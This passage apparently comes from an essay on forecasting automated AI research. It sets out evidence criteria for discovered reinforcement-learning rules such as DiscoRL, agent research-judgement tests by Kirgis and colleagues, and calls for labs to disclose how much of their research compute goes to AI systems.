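| Finding a better rule | A discovered rule beats an equally tuned PPO on varied held-out tasks, and a second search repeats the result | Discovered rules lose their advantage when other groups retune PPO |
| Adopting it | A major library makes a discovered rule its default, or a laboratory trains a leading model with one | A rule with a confirmed and useful gain remains unused for years |
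| Speeding up AI progress | A controlled trial finds that one more point on the index raises research productivity by 15% or more | Productivity stops rising as models improve, because researchers are waiting for chips or data |

The most useful evidence from DiscoRL would come from searches with 50, 100, 200 and 400 environments, all using the same total compute, with the resulting algorithms tested on the same held-out tasks. Steady gains would support the claim that automated methods will lead algorithm design, and a plateau after 100 environments would count against it.

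The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found may not last, since newer models have already overtaken the ones they tested. They plan to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the original papers' authors accepted several of the new submissions, forecasts for automated discovery should rise considerably, because the agents would have shown the judgement they lacked before. More benchmark wins would matter less, since agents already do well when the scoring metric is fixed.

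Evidence about how automated discovery affects AI progress will have to come mainly from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI models for research, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, that could be a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would imply very different forecasts.
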